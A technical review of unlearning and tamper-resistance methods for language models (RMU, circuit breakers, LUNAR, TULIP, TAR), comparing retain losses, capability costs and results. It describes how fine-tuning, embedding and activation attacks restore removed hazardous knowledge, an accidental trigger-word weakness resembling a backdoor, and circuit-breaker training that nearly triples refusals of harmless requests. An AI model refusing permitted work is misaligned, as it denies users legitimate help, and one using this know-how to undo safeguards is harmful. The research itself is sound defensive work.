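RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell by one or two points. Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models and reported that fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity knowledge.

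Other groups have measured larger capability losses from RMU. In *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which also used Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered MMLU from 58.9% to 51.2% in the biology experiment, although WMDP fell only to 45.2%. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.8% on MMLU after RMU training on cybersecurity text. Combining RMU with CIR, Sondej and Yang's method of filtering each update, gave an MMLU score of 64.1% at almost the same level of forgetting. How much capability a model keeps evidently depends heavily on the settings and the rest of the training method, not only on the retain loss.

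In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found that RMU's forget loss fails to converge when the activations are already longer than the setting c, which makes the method less effective at middle and later layers. Their version, Adaptive RMU, replaces c with a multiple of the length of the reference model's activation on the same text and leaves the retain loss unchanged.

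### Circuit breakers

RMU targets knowledge. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, applied the same idea to behaviour. They wanted a model's internal processing to break down whenever it starts to produce a harmful reply, however the user obtained it. Their method, Representation Rerouting, has the loss

L = w_F · max(0, cos(h(x_F), h_ref(x_F))) + w_R · ‖h(x_R) − h_ref(x_R)‖.

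The first term is the cosine similarity between the model's and the reference model's activations on the same harmful text. It starts at 1. Negative values are set to zero, so pushing the activations past perpendicular does not lower the loss further. The second term is the unsquared distance between the two models' activations on retain text.

The weights change during training. At step n of N,

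w_F = α(1 − n/2N) and w_R = αn/2N.

For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 steps, so the weight on harmful text fell from 10 to 5 while the retain weight rose from 0 to 5. Early updates could change the activations almost freely, and later updates had to repair more of the damage to the model's performance on harmless text.

RMU's forget loss keeps changing the activation until it equals its target, whereas the rerouting loss is flat once the activations are perpendicular. The rerouting loss then no longer conflicts with the retain loss unless the activations on harmful text drift back. It also needs no target length. Zou and colleagues found that RMU's forget loss did not converge on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B it converged and made the model safer than rerouting did, with an average attack success of 2.8% against 7.0%, but the MT-Bench score was lower, at 7.1 against 7.5.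 These comparisons varied the forget loss, so they do not show how much the unsquared retain loss contributes.

Zou and colleagues compared activations at layers 10 and 20 and trained low-rank adapters in all layers up to 20. Training took 20 minutes on one processor. The retain set contained ordinary conversations and the harmless XSTest prompts. For Llama-3-8B, which already refused many harmful requests, they added examples of those refusals.

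A refusal is about the same dangerous subject as the harmful reply it replaces, so training that scrambles the reply can easily scramble the refusal too. Zou and colleagues tested this by leaving refusals out of the retain set. The average success rate across six attacks fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the model's MT-Bench score also fell below the 8.0 it reached with refusals included.

### What circuit breakers cost

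The next table compares the two models before and after training. All figures except MT-Bench are percentages.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 8.05 → 8.00 | 7.60 → 7.53 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 68.8 → 68.3 | 65.4 → 65.4 |
| MMLU | 65.6 → 65.0 | 59.1 → 58.9 |
| HellaSwag | 78.6 → 76.8 | 84.8 → 82.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 → 78.5 | 42.9 → 44.1 |
| Refusals of real user requests | 2.2 → 6.2 | 2.0 → 3.4 |
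| Average attack success | 38.1 → 3.8 | 76.7 → 9.8 |

Zou and colleagues describe the loss of capability as less than 1%. That is true of MT-Bench and the six-test average, but both models' scores fell by about two points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, held steady or rose. Llama-3-8B also kept its ability to call software tools, scoring 76.0% on a standard test, up from 74.8%.

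The clearest drawback is a rise in refusals. XSTest was in the retain set and so was no longer a fair test of over-refusal. Zou and colleagues instead used 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B refused about 31 of them, up from about 11. The count for models with circuit breakers also includes replies that a statistical check flagged as garbled. Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, refused 20.6% of the same requests, so the new rate was not high by the standards of 2024. Still, it nearly tripled, while the MT-Bench score barely changed.

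The attack figures are averages over ten settings, including one with no attack. Most of the others work through text, but one alters the vectors that represent the prompt, and another tampers with the model's internal activations while it runs. Attack success in that last setting fell from 91.2% to 8.7% on Llama-3-8B. The fall in the average from 38.1% to 3.8% is good evidence that the safeguard resists hostile prompts. Because none of the ten settings changed the model's weights, the results don't show whether the safeguard would survive fine-tuning.

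### LUNAR and its successors

A model trained with RMU or circuit breakers may answer with gibberish, which is unhelpful to someone who asked in good faith. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, instead move the activations on forget text to a region where the model already says that it can't answer. They collect reference prompts that produce such replies, for example questions about imaginary countries, and compute

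r = (mean activation on the reference prompts) − (mean activation on the forget text).

The target for each forget token is its original activation plus r, and the target for each retain token is its original activation. The loss is the unsquared distance between the model's current activations and these targets.

In the basic version, LUNAR trains only the last weight matrix in the MLP of a chosen layer. This matrix acts linearly on its input, so the best weights can be found directly by least squares. Training can move the output by r on all the forget text and leave the retain text untouched only if there is a direction w whose dot product with the matrix's input is 1 for every forget token and 0 for every retain token. Adding r wᵀ to the matrix then achieves both aims, as in the two-parameter example. If some retain token has the same input as a forget token, no such direction exists,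 and training has to compromise between the two aims.

Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR mostly on invented facts, such as the terms of contracts between fictional companies. Their main score combines f, the word overlap with the correct answers on forget questions, and r′, the overlap on retain questions:

100 × √(f² + (1 − r′)²).

A perfect score is 0. On the contracts, Llama-2-7B scored 7.8 with LUNAR, while the best competing method scored 22.8. But a few fictional contracts are much easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge than a whole science. When Kim and colleagues tried LUNAR on WMDP, it removed little of the hazardous knowledge and still lowered the MMLU score.

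TULIP, Kim and colleagues' own method, starts from the observation that a model settles on its answer at different layers for different inputs. For each forget token, the program applies the model's final output matrix to the activations of every layer and finds the first layer from which the correct answer stays on top. It then trains that layer's activation to be perpendicular to the vector that stands for the answer in the output matrix. Because this may change layers that other inputs need, TULIP's retain loss covers all of them:

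L_retain = mean over all layers of ‖h(x_R) − h_ref(x_R)‖².

The results below are percentages for Zephyr-7B, with separate training runs for the two subjects. GradDiff, included for comparison, raises the ordinary prediction loss on forget text and lowers it on retain text, with no activation penalty.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 42.7 | 58.8 | 64.7 | 58.9 |
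| GradDiff | 27.7 | 55.9 | 49.8 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 34.9 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 51.2 |
| LUNAR | 40.8 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 52.7 |
| TULIP | 26.7 | 58.5 | 37.0 | 52.8 |

TULIP removed nearly all the measured cybersecurity knowledge while barely lowering the MMLU score. In biology, every method lowered MMLU by at least six points, and none brought the WMDP score down close to 25%. Anchoring all the layers did not prevent the MMLU loss, which suggests that hazardous biology overlaps more than cybersecurity does with the other knowledge MMLU tests.

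Dang, Nguyen and colleagues kept RMU's squared retain loss but changed the target for forget text. They replaced the random vector with a direction that represents a concept, such as truthfulness, and added it to the original activation. Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, and its MMLU score from 58.4% to 54.9%. Its score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. This shows that the model's behaviour can change in a general way even while the penalty holds its activations on Wikipedia text in place. More truthful answers are a welcome side effect, but a direction for some other trait could have an unwelcome one.

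In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) add a little random noise to the activations on retain text during training, because a single word from the forget set can otherwise disrupt an unlearned model's answer to a harmless question.

### Alternatives to matching activations

The simplest alternative is to keep training the model on retain text in the ordinary way. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the word that comes next in the text. Suppose the text reads "The soup was hot", and that after "was" the reference model gives probabilities of 50% to "hot", 30% to "cold" and 20% to "good". If unlearning changes these to 50%, 10% and 40%, the ordinary loss on this word stays the same, even though the model's predictions have changed. The loss would also fall if the probability of "hot" rose to 100%,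 so ordinary training can move the model away from its original behaviour. On the other hand, it can teach the model something new, which matching a frozen reference can't do.

A second alternative is to match the reference model's output probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p_ref(v) · ln(p_ref(v)/p(v)),

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. In the soup example it is 0.3 ln 3 + 0.2 ln 0.5, or about 0.19, so it registers the change that the ordinary loss misses. *GRIP* (2026) describes this advantage as keeping the model close to its original behaviour "rather than only to its labels". According to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), KL is the standard choice in gradient-based unlearning, and it penalises a model most for giving low probability to words that the original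 model was confident about. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) replaces it with a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose gradients have a lower upper limit.

Matching activations is stricter than matching outputs in one way, because very different activations can lead to the same prediction. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) lists RMU's squared distance among the common retain losses and describes its purpose as keeping internal activations close to the reference model's. Matching activations can also take less compute, because the program can stop at the chosen layer. But the distance between activations doesn't reliably indicate how much the prediction has changed. A short move in a direction that later layers depend on may change the prediction more than a long move in a direction they don't use. The activation penalty is still larger for the long move,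 whereas KL measures the effect on the prediction directly.

A third option is to penalise changes to the weights. For the single linear layer in the earlier calculation, with weight change ΔW, this penalty is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. The squared activation penalty is the sum of ‖ΔW a_R‖² over the retain text's activations a_R, so it penalises a weight change only to the extent that the change alters the layer's output on retain text. Suppose that harmless text always has the activation (1, 0) and hazardous text always has (0, 1). Changing the second column of W then affects only the hazardous text. The activation penalty for this change is zero, but the weight penalty is as large as for an equal change to the first column, which would affect only harmless text.

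Staying close to the original weights may also make a safeguard fragile. Shen and colleagues point to evidence that many unlearning methods make small updates to preserve general ability, and that routine compression can then restore much of the forgotten knowledge. LUNAR, by contrast, makes large changes to a small part of the model. When Llama-2-7B was compressed after unlearning with LUNAR, the overlap with the forgotten answers rose only from 0.007 to 0.167, and in Gemma-7B it didn't rise at all.

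Direct comparisons of these options are scarce because methods with different retain losses usually have different forget losses too. Li and colleagues compared RMU with SCRUB, which matches output probabilities on retain text, and with SSD, which shrinks weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. On Zephyr-7B, MMLU was 57.1% after RMU, 51.2% after SCRUB and 40.7% after SSD, and RMU also removed the largest amount of hazardous knowledge. But SCRUB and SSD came from image classification, and Li and colleagues note that SCRUB is known to do badly when most of the relevant training examples are missing, as they were here.

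An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that where in the model forgetting happens may matter as much as the form of the retain loss. They applied the GradDiff and NPO objectives, which normally act on the model's final output, at the layer that TULIP picks for each input. On a set of questions about fictional authors, Llama-3.1-8B's score for retained ability, measured by overlap with the correct answers, rose from 0.80 to 0.94 with GradDiff and from 0.86 to 0.95 with NPO. A model that was never trained on the forget set also scored 0.94. These results come from a single run, but they show that a method can avoid most of the damage without matching activations if its updates don't change the later layers.

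## What anchoring leaves unprotected

A model can have a low retain loss and still lose abilities its users need, because the loss measures only how far activations moved, on average, on the texts the developer chose.

### Abilities missing from the retain set

The retain loss that Tamirisa and colleagues use in TAR is

L_retain = mean over x_R of [prediction loss on x_R + ‖h(x_R) − h_ref(x_R)‖²],

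so it combines ordinary training with anchoring. An ability that no retain text exercises contributes nothing to this average, and a rare one contributes very little. Suppose that two of 1,000 retain texts are about organic chemistry. If training moves the activations on those two texts by a distance of 3 and leaves the rest in place, the average squared distance is 2 × 9/1,000 = 0.018. A shift of just 0.15 on every text would give 0.0225. The penalty is therefore lower for severe damage to chemistry than for a slight shift everywhere that might not change a single answer.

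Dang and colleagues measured a case of this with Wikipedia as the retain set and a concept direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment. They tested the models on labelling negative sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews. Unlearning with the sentiment direction reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 82.5% to 43.9%, while a random direction with the same retain loss reduced it to 77.1%. The MMLU scores of the two unlearned models differed by only one point (54.8% and 55.8%), so MMLU would not have revealed the 33-point gap on negative reviews. Mistral-7B fell from 95.3% to 55.4% with the sentiment direction and to 93.9% with the random one.

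Including a subject in the retain set doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its ability in that subject either. Sondej and Yang used web pages on biology or computing as retain text and checked for damage on Wikipedia articles. With GradDiff, training on the retain set had difficulty preventing damage to predictions on the Wikipedia articles, and often on unused pages from the retain collection too. GradDiff has no activation penalty, so this is only indirect evidence about anchoring, but any retain loss computed on a sample of texts could have the same problem.

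Capability tests can have the same gaps as retain sets. Tamirisa and colleagues measured benign capability on MMLU without the subjects related to the hazard. For the biosecurity version of TAR, the score therefore omitted the part of biology where damage was most likely.

### Two versions of one safeguard

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues released a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a biosecurity safeguard from TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering. They replaced it in October because, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues explained in the project's code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024), they had found contaminated data in the instruction-following part of the retain set. The contamination consisted of many examples related to biology, according to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Training on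 the retain set had therefore been preserving knowledge that the rest of the training was meant to remove.

Qi and colleagues had already tested the first model, which scored 24.0% on the biology questions of WMDP in the standard exam format. That is about the same as guessing, while the original Llama model scored 71.1%. But the standard program checks only which answer letter the model gives the highest probability. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers find the chosen option in the full reply, the first model scored above 45%, which showed that it had kept much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

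The second model's accuracy, by contrast, stayed between 24.3% and 28.1% in four prompt formats and did not jump when Qi and colleagues judged its full replies. However, the model could no longer answer elementary biology questions. Its reply to "What is microbiology?" was code fragments mixed with Korean and Thai words. Its reply to "Define enzymes" was similar and ended by repeating "1." over and over.

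A retain loss protects whatever the retain texts have in common with other texts, including hazardous ones. The biology examples in the first retain set helped preserve activations that elementary and hazardous biology share. The second retain set lacked those examples, so little in it protected elementary biology. This is like the earlier two-parameter example with k close to 1, where separation takes very large changes.

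A developer could write retain texts on elementary biology and check each one for hazardous content, but someone would have to decide what counts as hazardous. Li and colleagues' experience with RMU also suggests that training on even harmless biology papers can restore some of what the model should forget.

The forget set has a similar problem. Sondej and Yang point out that the existing forget sets for biology and cybersecurity contain mostly harmless text, so the forget loss also acts on many ordinary words and concepts. They had a language model write short sentences that state little more than the fact behind each WMDP question, and found that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the damage to general performance. But their forget sets covered only 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions. They estimate that real protection would require orders of magnitude more facts, which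 experts would have to write down and which would be dangerous to publish.

### One hundred harmless biology questions

Qi and colleagues measured the garbling with BenignBio, a set of 100 general biology questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers checked by hand that none asked for knowledge useful for weapons. Each model answered them, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, then computed the perplexity of the answers:

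perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i),

where p_i is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the i-th of N tokens, based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. Garbled text is hard to predict, so its perplexity is usually high.

When the questions were in a plain format, the answers had a perplexity of 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. Qi and colleagues also tried the chat format, and both formats with a special token that marks the beginning of a text.

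| Prompt format | Original model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| Chat | 5.8 | 2.4 | 45.0 |
| Plain, with beginning marker | 3.4 | 3.2 | 91.6 |
| Chat, with beginning marker | 6.0 | 7.1 | 59.0 |

Perplexity measures fluency rather than accuracy, so a model that fluently described enzymes as a kind of mineral would score well. Repetition can also lower perplexity, because after a long run of "1." GPT-2 assigns a high probability to another one. The first TAR model's perplexity was lower than the original model's in two formats, but this is little evidence that TAR made it better at biology. The table doesn't show whether the first model's answers were worse than the original's. The second model's perplexity, however, was more than four times the original's in every format, and the sample answers confirm that its text was garbled.

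BenignBio also has no comparison set on another subject. The second model produced similar nonsense on a school math problem, so general damage could explain some of its trouble with biology. But its biology answers were much less fluent than the first model's, even though it scored higher on five of the seven general benchmarks that Qi and colleagues ran. The missing biology text is therefore the more likely reason for the difference, although this compares only one pair of models.

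### Hazardous terms in harmless questions

Some harmless questions contain words that are common in the forget set, such as an economist's question about how SARS-CoV-2 affected air travel. Dang and colleagues tested how unlearned models handle such questions in their 2025 work on random perturbations. They replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the hazardous biology texts. The correct option was still there, and the new option was usually absurd, so the questions should have become easier, if anything.

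Three unlearning methods that redirect activations reduced accuracy by an average of 23.3% relative to the original model. The reduction was 19.0% for RMU, 20.8% for a variant that adds a random vector to the original activation, and 30.2% for Adaptive RMU. Six methods that work on output probabilities reduced accuracy by an average of 43.3%. For a model that starts at 58%, these averages would mean scores of about 44% and 33%.

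Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker creates by adding training examples that make the model misbehave when a trigger word appears. Unlearning can create a similar weakness by accident, because the forget loss trains the model to associate hazardous terms with a disrupted activation. Later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so a single disrupted term can affect how the model processes everything after it. The retain loss does little to correct this if the term never appears in harmless text. SARS-CoV-2 could not have appeared in the harmless text used in these experiments, because the Wikipedia collection dates from 2016 and the virus was named in 2020.

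Accuracy on the altered questions also tended to fall as Dang and colleagues increased RMU's target length, c. Deeper layers need a larger c for effective forgetting, so the researchers suggest applying RMU at earlier layers.

With the random noise δ that they add as a remedy, the retain loss for methods such as RMU becomes

mean ‖h(x_R) − (h_ref(x_R) + δ)‖².

The noise recovered an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for the methods that redirect activations and 51.7% for the others. For RMU itself, it recovered only 34.2%. Scores on WMDP and the unaltered MMLU questions stayed about the same, and most changes on eight other tests were below one point. Too much noise lowered accuracy again.

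Dang and colleagues also derive an approximate probability that the term no longer raises the model's loss on a harmless question:

P = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + ‖g′‖/‖g‖)].

Here η is the variance of the disturbance that the term causes, ν is the variance of the added noise, and g and g′ are the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations, without and with the term. If the two variances are equal and the gradients have the same length, P is about 0.35. Quadrupling ν raises P to 0.42, but no amount of noise can raise it above 0.5, so even in theory the remedy gives only partial protection.

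The main test used one term, placed in the answer options of an exam. It shows that the weakness exists, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

### Distance and function

Anchoring can fail even on text that the retain set covers well, because the later layers depend on some directions more than others. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the later layers compute the score

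s = 10h₁ + 0.1h₂.

The model answers correctly when s is positive. The reference activation is (0.2, 5), which gives s = 2.5. Now compare two changes:

| New activation | Squared distance from reference | Score s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 5) | 0.09 | −0.5 | wrong |
| (0.2, 2) | 9 | 2.2 | right |

The penalty for the harmless change is 100 times the penalty for the change that ruins the answer, so training would favour the harmful change if both lowered the forget loss equally.

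In a real model, a small displacement d in the activation changes the output by about Jd, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each number in the activation. The squared size of the output change is dᵀJᵀJd, while the retain loss measures dᵀd. In the example, a one-unit change in h₁ has 10,000 times the squared effect of a one-unit change in h₂, but the retain loss penalizes both equally.

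J also varies from one text to another, as Dang and colleagues note in their analysis of disturbed activations, so a developer can't solve the problem by choosing one fixed set of weights for the directions. Matching output probabilities solves it for the retain texts.

Sondej and Yang found a related problem in the cosine similarity that circuit breakers use as a forget loss. If the original activation is (1, 0) and training adds (0, 10), the cosine similarity drops from 1 to about 0.1, even though the first number, which carried the original information, hasn't changed. In their experiments, training on cosine similarity tended to make activations longer. They replaced it with the dot product, which would stay at 1 in this example, so adding the vector would not reduce the loss. The same amount of unlearning then did much less damage to the rest of the model.

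### When the retain loss undoes the safeguard

The retain loss can restore hazardous knowledge even if the retain set contains none of it, because the overlap that spreads damage from hazardous to harmless text also spreads improvements from harmless to hazardous text. In the earlier single-layer example, suppressing a hazardous text F harmed predictions on a harmless text H 72% as much as predictions on F. By the same formula, a training step that improves predictions on H improves predictions on F 72% as much.

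Sondej and Yang saw a reversal of this kind when they applied circuit breakers to cybersecurity knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, with web pages on computing and technology as the retain set. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell at first, then abruptly rose again within the same run as the retain loss undid the earlier forgetting. They also found that small changes to the settings of circuit breakers or GradDiff could shift the balance between forgetting and retaining.

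They think this probably happens because these methods remove general concepts that the retain text also uses, so training on the retain text puts those concepts back. This would explain why forgetting can reverse, but not why it reversed so suddenly. A retain set further from computing might have caused less conflict but protected less of the model's ordinary computing knowledge.

A developer who monitors only the retain loss could miss such a reversal, because undoing the safeguard tends to bring the activations closer to the reference. Measuring hazardous knowledge throughout the run would reveal the reversal.

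Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, reduces the conflict by filtering common concepts out of each forget update. It can work without a retain loss, though it gave better results with one.

Stopping the circuit-breaker run before the reversal would not have produced a durable safeguard. Sondej and Yang took the model from the point in the run where its accuracy on the hazardous questions was lowest and tested how well the forgetting survived further training. The forgetting was even less robust at that point than at the end of the run.

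## Training against simulated tampering, and the cost its authors measured

RMU and circuit breakers change how a model behaves at release, but their losses don't account for someone training the model further. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) accounts for this by repeatedly attacking a copy of the model during safety training and adjusting the model itself so that such attacks achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues first posted the method in August 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

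### An attack inside every training step

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used one called Random Mapping. It gives each token in the vocabulary its own fixed random vector r(x) and minimises

1 − |cos(h(x_F), r(x_F))| + prediction loss on x_R

at every layer. Unlike RMU, Random Mapping doesn't anchor the activations on retain text and relies on ordinary training there.

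The second phase then repeats four steps:

1. The program copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
2. It tests the attacked copy on other hazardous text and computes the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, which is low when the copy does badly.
3. It runs the unattacked model on harmless text and computes the gradient of the retain loss, which combines ordinary prediction loss with the activation penalty.
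4. It adds the two gradients, with weights λ_TR and λ_retain, updates θ and discards the attacked copy. This completes one step of the outer loop.

In symbols, the program looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · mean over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

The first term depends on the attacked copy and the second on the model as released, so nothing in the objective preserves general ability after an attack.

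The outer loop ran for 750 steps. The retain weight was always 1, while λ_TR was 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security. The simulated attacks used 80% of the hazardous text and L_TR used the other 20%, so the loss measures how well the copy has learned the subject rather than memorized particular passages.

A single simulated attack covers several shorter ones, because its weights after 20 steps are the ones a 20-step attack would have produced. The program computes L_TR at intervals during the attack, for example at every fourth step. Even so, 750 attacks of 64 steps take 48,000 fine-tuning steps, nearly a hundred times as many as a 500-step attack. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and list the computation needed for larger models among the method's limitations.

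### The gradient shortcut

The outer loop needs to know how a change to the released weights would affect the result of an attack. Write the attacked weights as θ′ = θ + Δ(θ), where Δ is everything the attacker's 64 steps change. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

(I + ∂Δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇L_TR(θ′).

The matrix ∂Δ/∂θ describes how each starting weight influences each of the attacker's changes. For 8 billion weights, it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and computing its effect would require backpropagating through the whole attack. TAR treats the matrix as zero, so it computes ∇L_TR at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the released ones.

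This shortcut treats a shift in the starting weights as shifting the final weights equally. If each step of the attack instead shrinks a weight by 10%, then after 64 steps the weight is at 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.12%, of its starting value. Any change in the starting value shrinks by the same factor, so the exact gradient is only about 0.12% of the one that the shortcut gives. The shortcut is nearly exact for weights that the attack barely changes.

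The approximation comes from meta-learning, where researchers use it to find starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. TAR uses it to find weights that make a model learn one subject slowly. No theorem guarantees that the approximation is accurate enough for this purpose, so the case for using it depends on how well the finished models resist attack.

### Entropy and the attacker's loss

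An attacker who fine-tunes a model on hazardous text lowers its cross-entropy loss on that text, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. One defence is to train the model so that this loss is as high as possible in the attacked copy, as an earlier method called MLAC did for smaller models. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce a very high loss in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss in later steps stayed low, so a real attacker would only have to keep training.

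TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions,

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so H reaches its maximum of ln 128,256, about 11.76, when the model treats them all as equally likely. With this loss, the entropy eventually stayed high along the entire simulated attack.

Suppose the attacked copy gives the correct token a probability of 1/128,256 and puts nearly all the rest on a single wrong token. Its cross-entropy is 11.76, the same as if it were guessing uniformly, but its entropy is only about 0.0001. Maximising cross-entropy therefore rewards confident mistakes, and a model can make those while keeping the underlying knowledge, for instance by swapping one word for another. A few training steps might reverse the swap. High entropy requires the model to spread its probability almost evenly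 across the possible answers.

That explanation is plausible but unproven, and Tamirisa and colleagues report entropy's advantage as an observation. They also note that cross-entropy has no upper limit, which can make training diverge. The missing limit can't be the only problem, because they capped cross-entropy in their comparison and the attacked model still recovered quickly.

### The price of resistance in three subjects

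The main results cover three hazardous subjects, with a separate safeguarded model for each. In the table, retained accuracy is the MMLU score excluding MMLU subjects related to the hazard, and hazardous accuracy is the score on the matching part of WMDP. The last column is the average over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two hazardous subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack three times, for 500 steps each time. All figures are percentages.

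| Subject and safeguard | Retained accuracy | Hazardous accuracy at release | Hazardous accuracy after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, none | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security, none | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemical security, RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
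| Cybersecurity, none | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

At release, the two safeguards look about equally effective, and RMU reduces retained accuracy much less. In biosecurity, RMU lowered retained accuracy by 1.5 points and TAR lowered it by 12.6. After the attacks, accuracy on hazardous questions was 64.9% with RMU and 35.2% with TAR. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, and the attacks restored 88% of the original model's advantage over guessing with RMU and 22% with TAR.

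TAR lowered retained accuracy by 11.7 points in chemical security and 7.5 in cybersecurity. Its average reduction across the three subjects was 10.6 points, compared with 1.2 for RMU. TAR's biosecurity model lost 30% of its margin above guessing on subjects unrelated to the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues also tested three more methods without simulated attacks. In biosecurity, all three kept retained accuracy at 65% or higher, but their hazardous accuracy was above 61% after attack. One of these methods maximises the released model's entropy on hazardous text. Its hazardous accuracy rose from 33.2% to 65.8% under attack, so maximising entropy protects little unless the training also simulates tampering.

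Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted two earlier methods that simulate tampering. MLAC, even with its loss capped, left the biosecurity model with 49.1% retained accuracy, and attacks raised its hazardous accuracy to 50.6%. It reduced retained accuracy more than TAR and protected less. SOPHON held hazardous accuracy to 28.3% after attacks, which is better than TAR, but its retained accuracy was 27.2%, close to that of the model with random weights. Both methods were designed for other kinds of model, and their inventors might have adapted them more successfully.

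The 12.6 points do not include the loss of ordinary biology knowledge, which was probably TAR's largest side effect in biosecurity. To build part of the forget set, Tamirisa and colleagues used a language model to select 7,558 passages about cell biology from a collection of biology texts. Cell biology makes up much of any introductory biology course.

### Where the lost points went

Further experiments on the biosecurity model separate the two phases and vary the weight on the tamper-resistance loss.

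| Training | Retained accuracy | Hazardous accuracy at release | Hazardous accuracy after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Both, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Random Mapping, the initial safeguard, lowered general capability by 7.6 points when used alone, more than half of TAR's total drop, and attacks mostly undid its protection. Training only against simulated attacks lowered capability by 4.8 points and gave almost the same result after tampering as the full method. But that model scored 47.3% on hazardous questions at release, so a malicious user would do better with the unmodified model than with an average attack. TAR includes the initial safeguard to lower that score before release.

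RMU closes a similar gap while lowering the same original model's capability score by 1.5 points. TAR can start from other safeguards, so a first phase that reduced capability less might have made the total loss smaller, although the second phase might work less well from a different starting point.

Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy on hazardous knowledge after attacks by 4.7 points and accuracy on retained knowledge by 7.8 points. Tamirisa and colleagues used the higher setting for their main results. A developer who cared more about general ability could reasonably choose the lower one, losing 4.8 points of retained accuracy in total and accepting a hazardous accuracy of about 40% after an attack.

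### Two candidates for the reference checkpoint

The paper's step-by-step algorithm uses the original Llama model, before any safeguard, as the reference for the retain loss, but the equation that defines the loss uses the model after Random Mapping. *Official Repository for "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs"* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), the guide to the released code, doesn't specify which reference the code uses.

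The choice of reference model matters because Random Mapping had already lowered retained accuracy to 59.7%. If the resulting model is the reference, the activation penalty is zero when training leaves all of that damage in place, and it rises when training repairs any of it.

The earlier one-parameter example shows the effect. The forget loss pulled an activation towards 10, a penalty with weight 9 pulled it towards its original value of 0, and it settled at 1. If an initial safeguard has already moved the activation to 2, and the penalty pulls towards 2 instead, the activation settles at 2.8. With a weight of 99, it settles at 0.1 if the reference is the original model and at 2.08 if the reference is the safeguarded one. With the safeguarded reference, no penalty weight brings the activation below 2.

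Using the original model as the reference has a drawback too, because a retain loss can undo a safeguard by restoring activations that hazardous text also uses. A safeguarded reference doesn't counteract the initial safeguard in this way.

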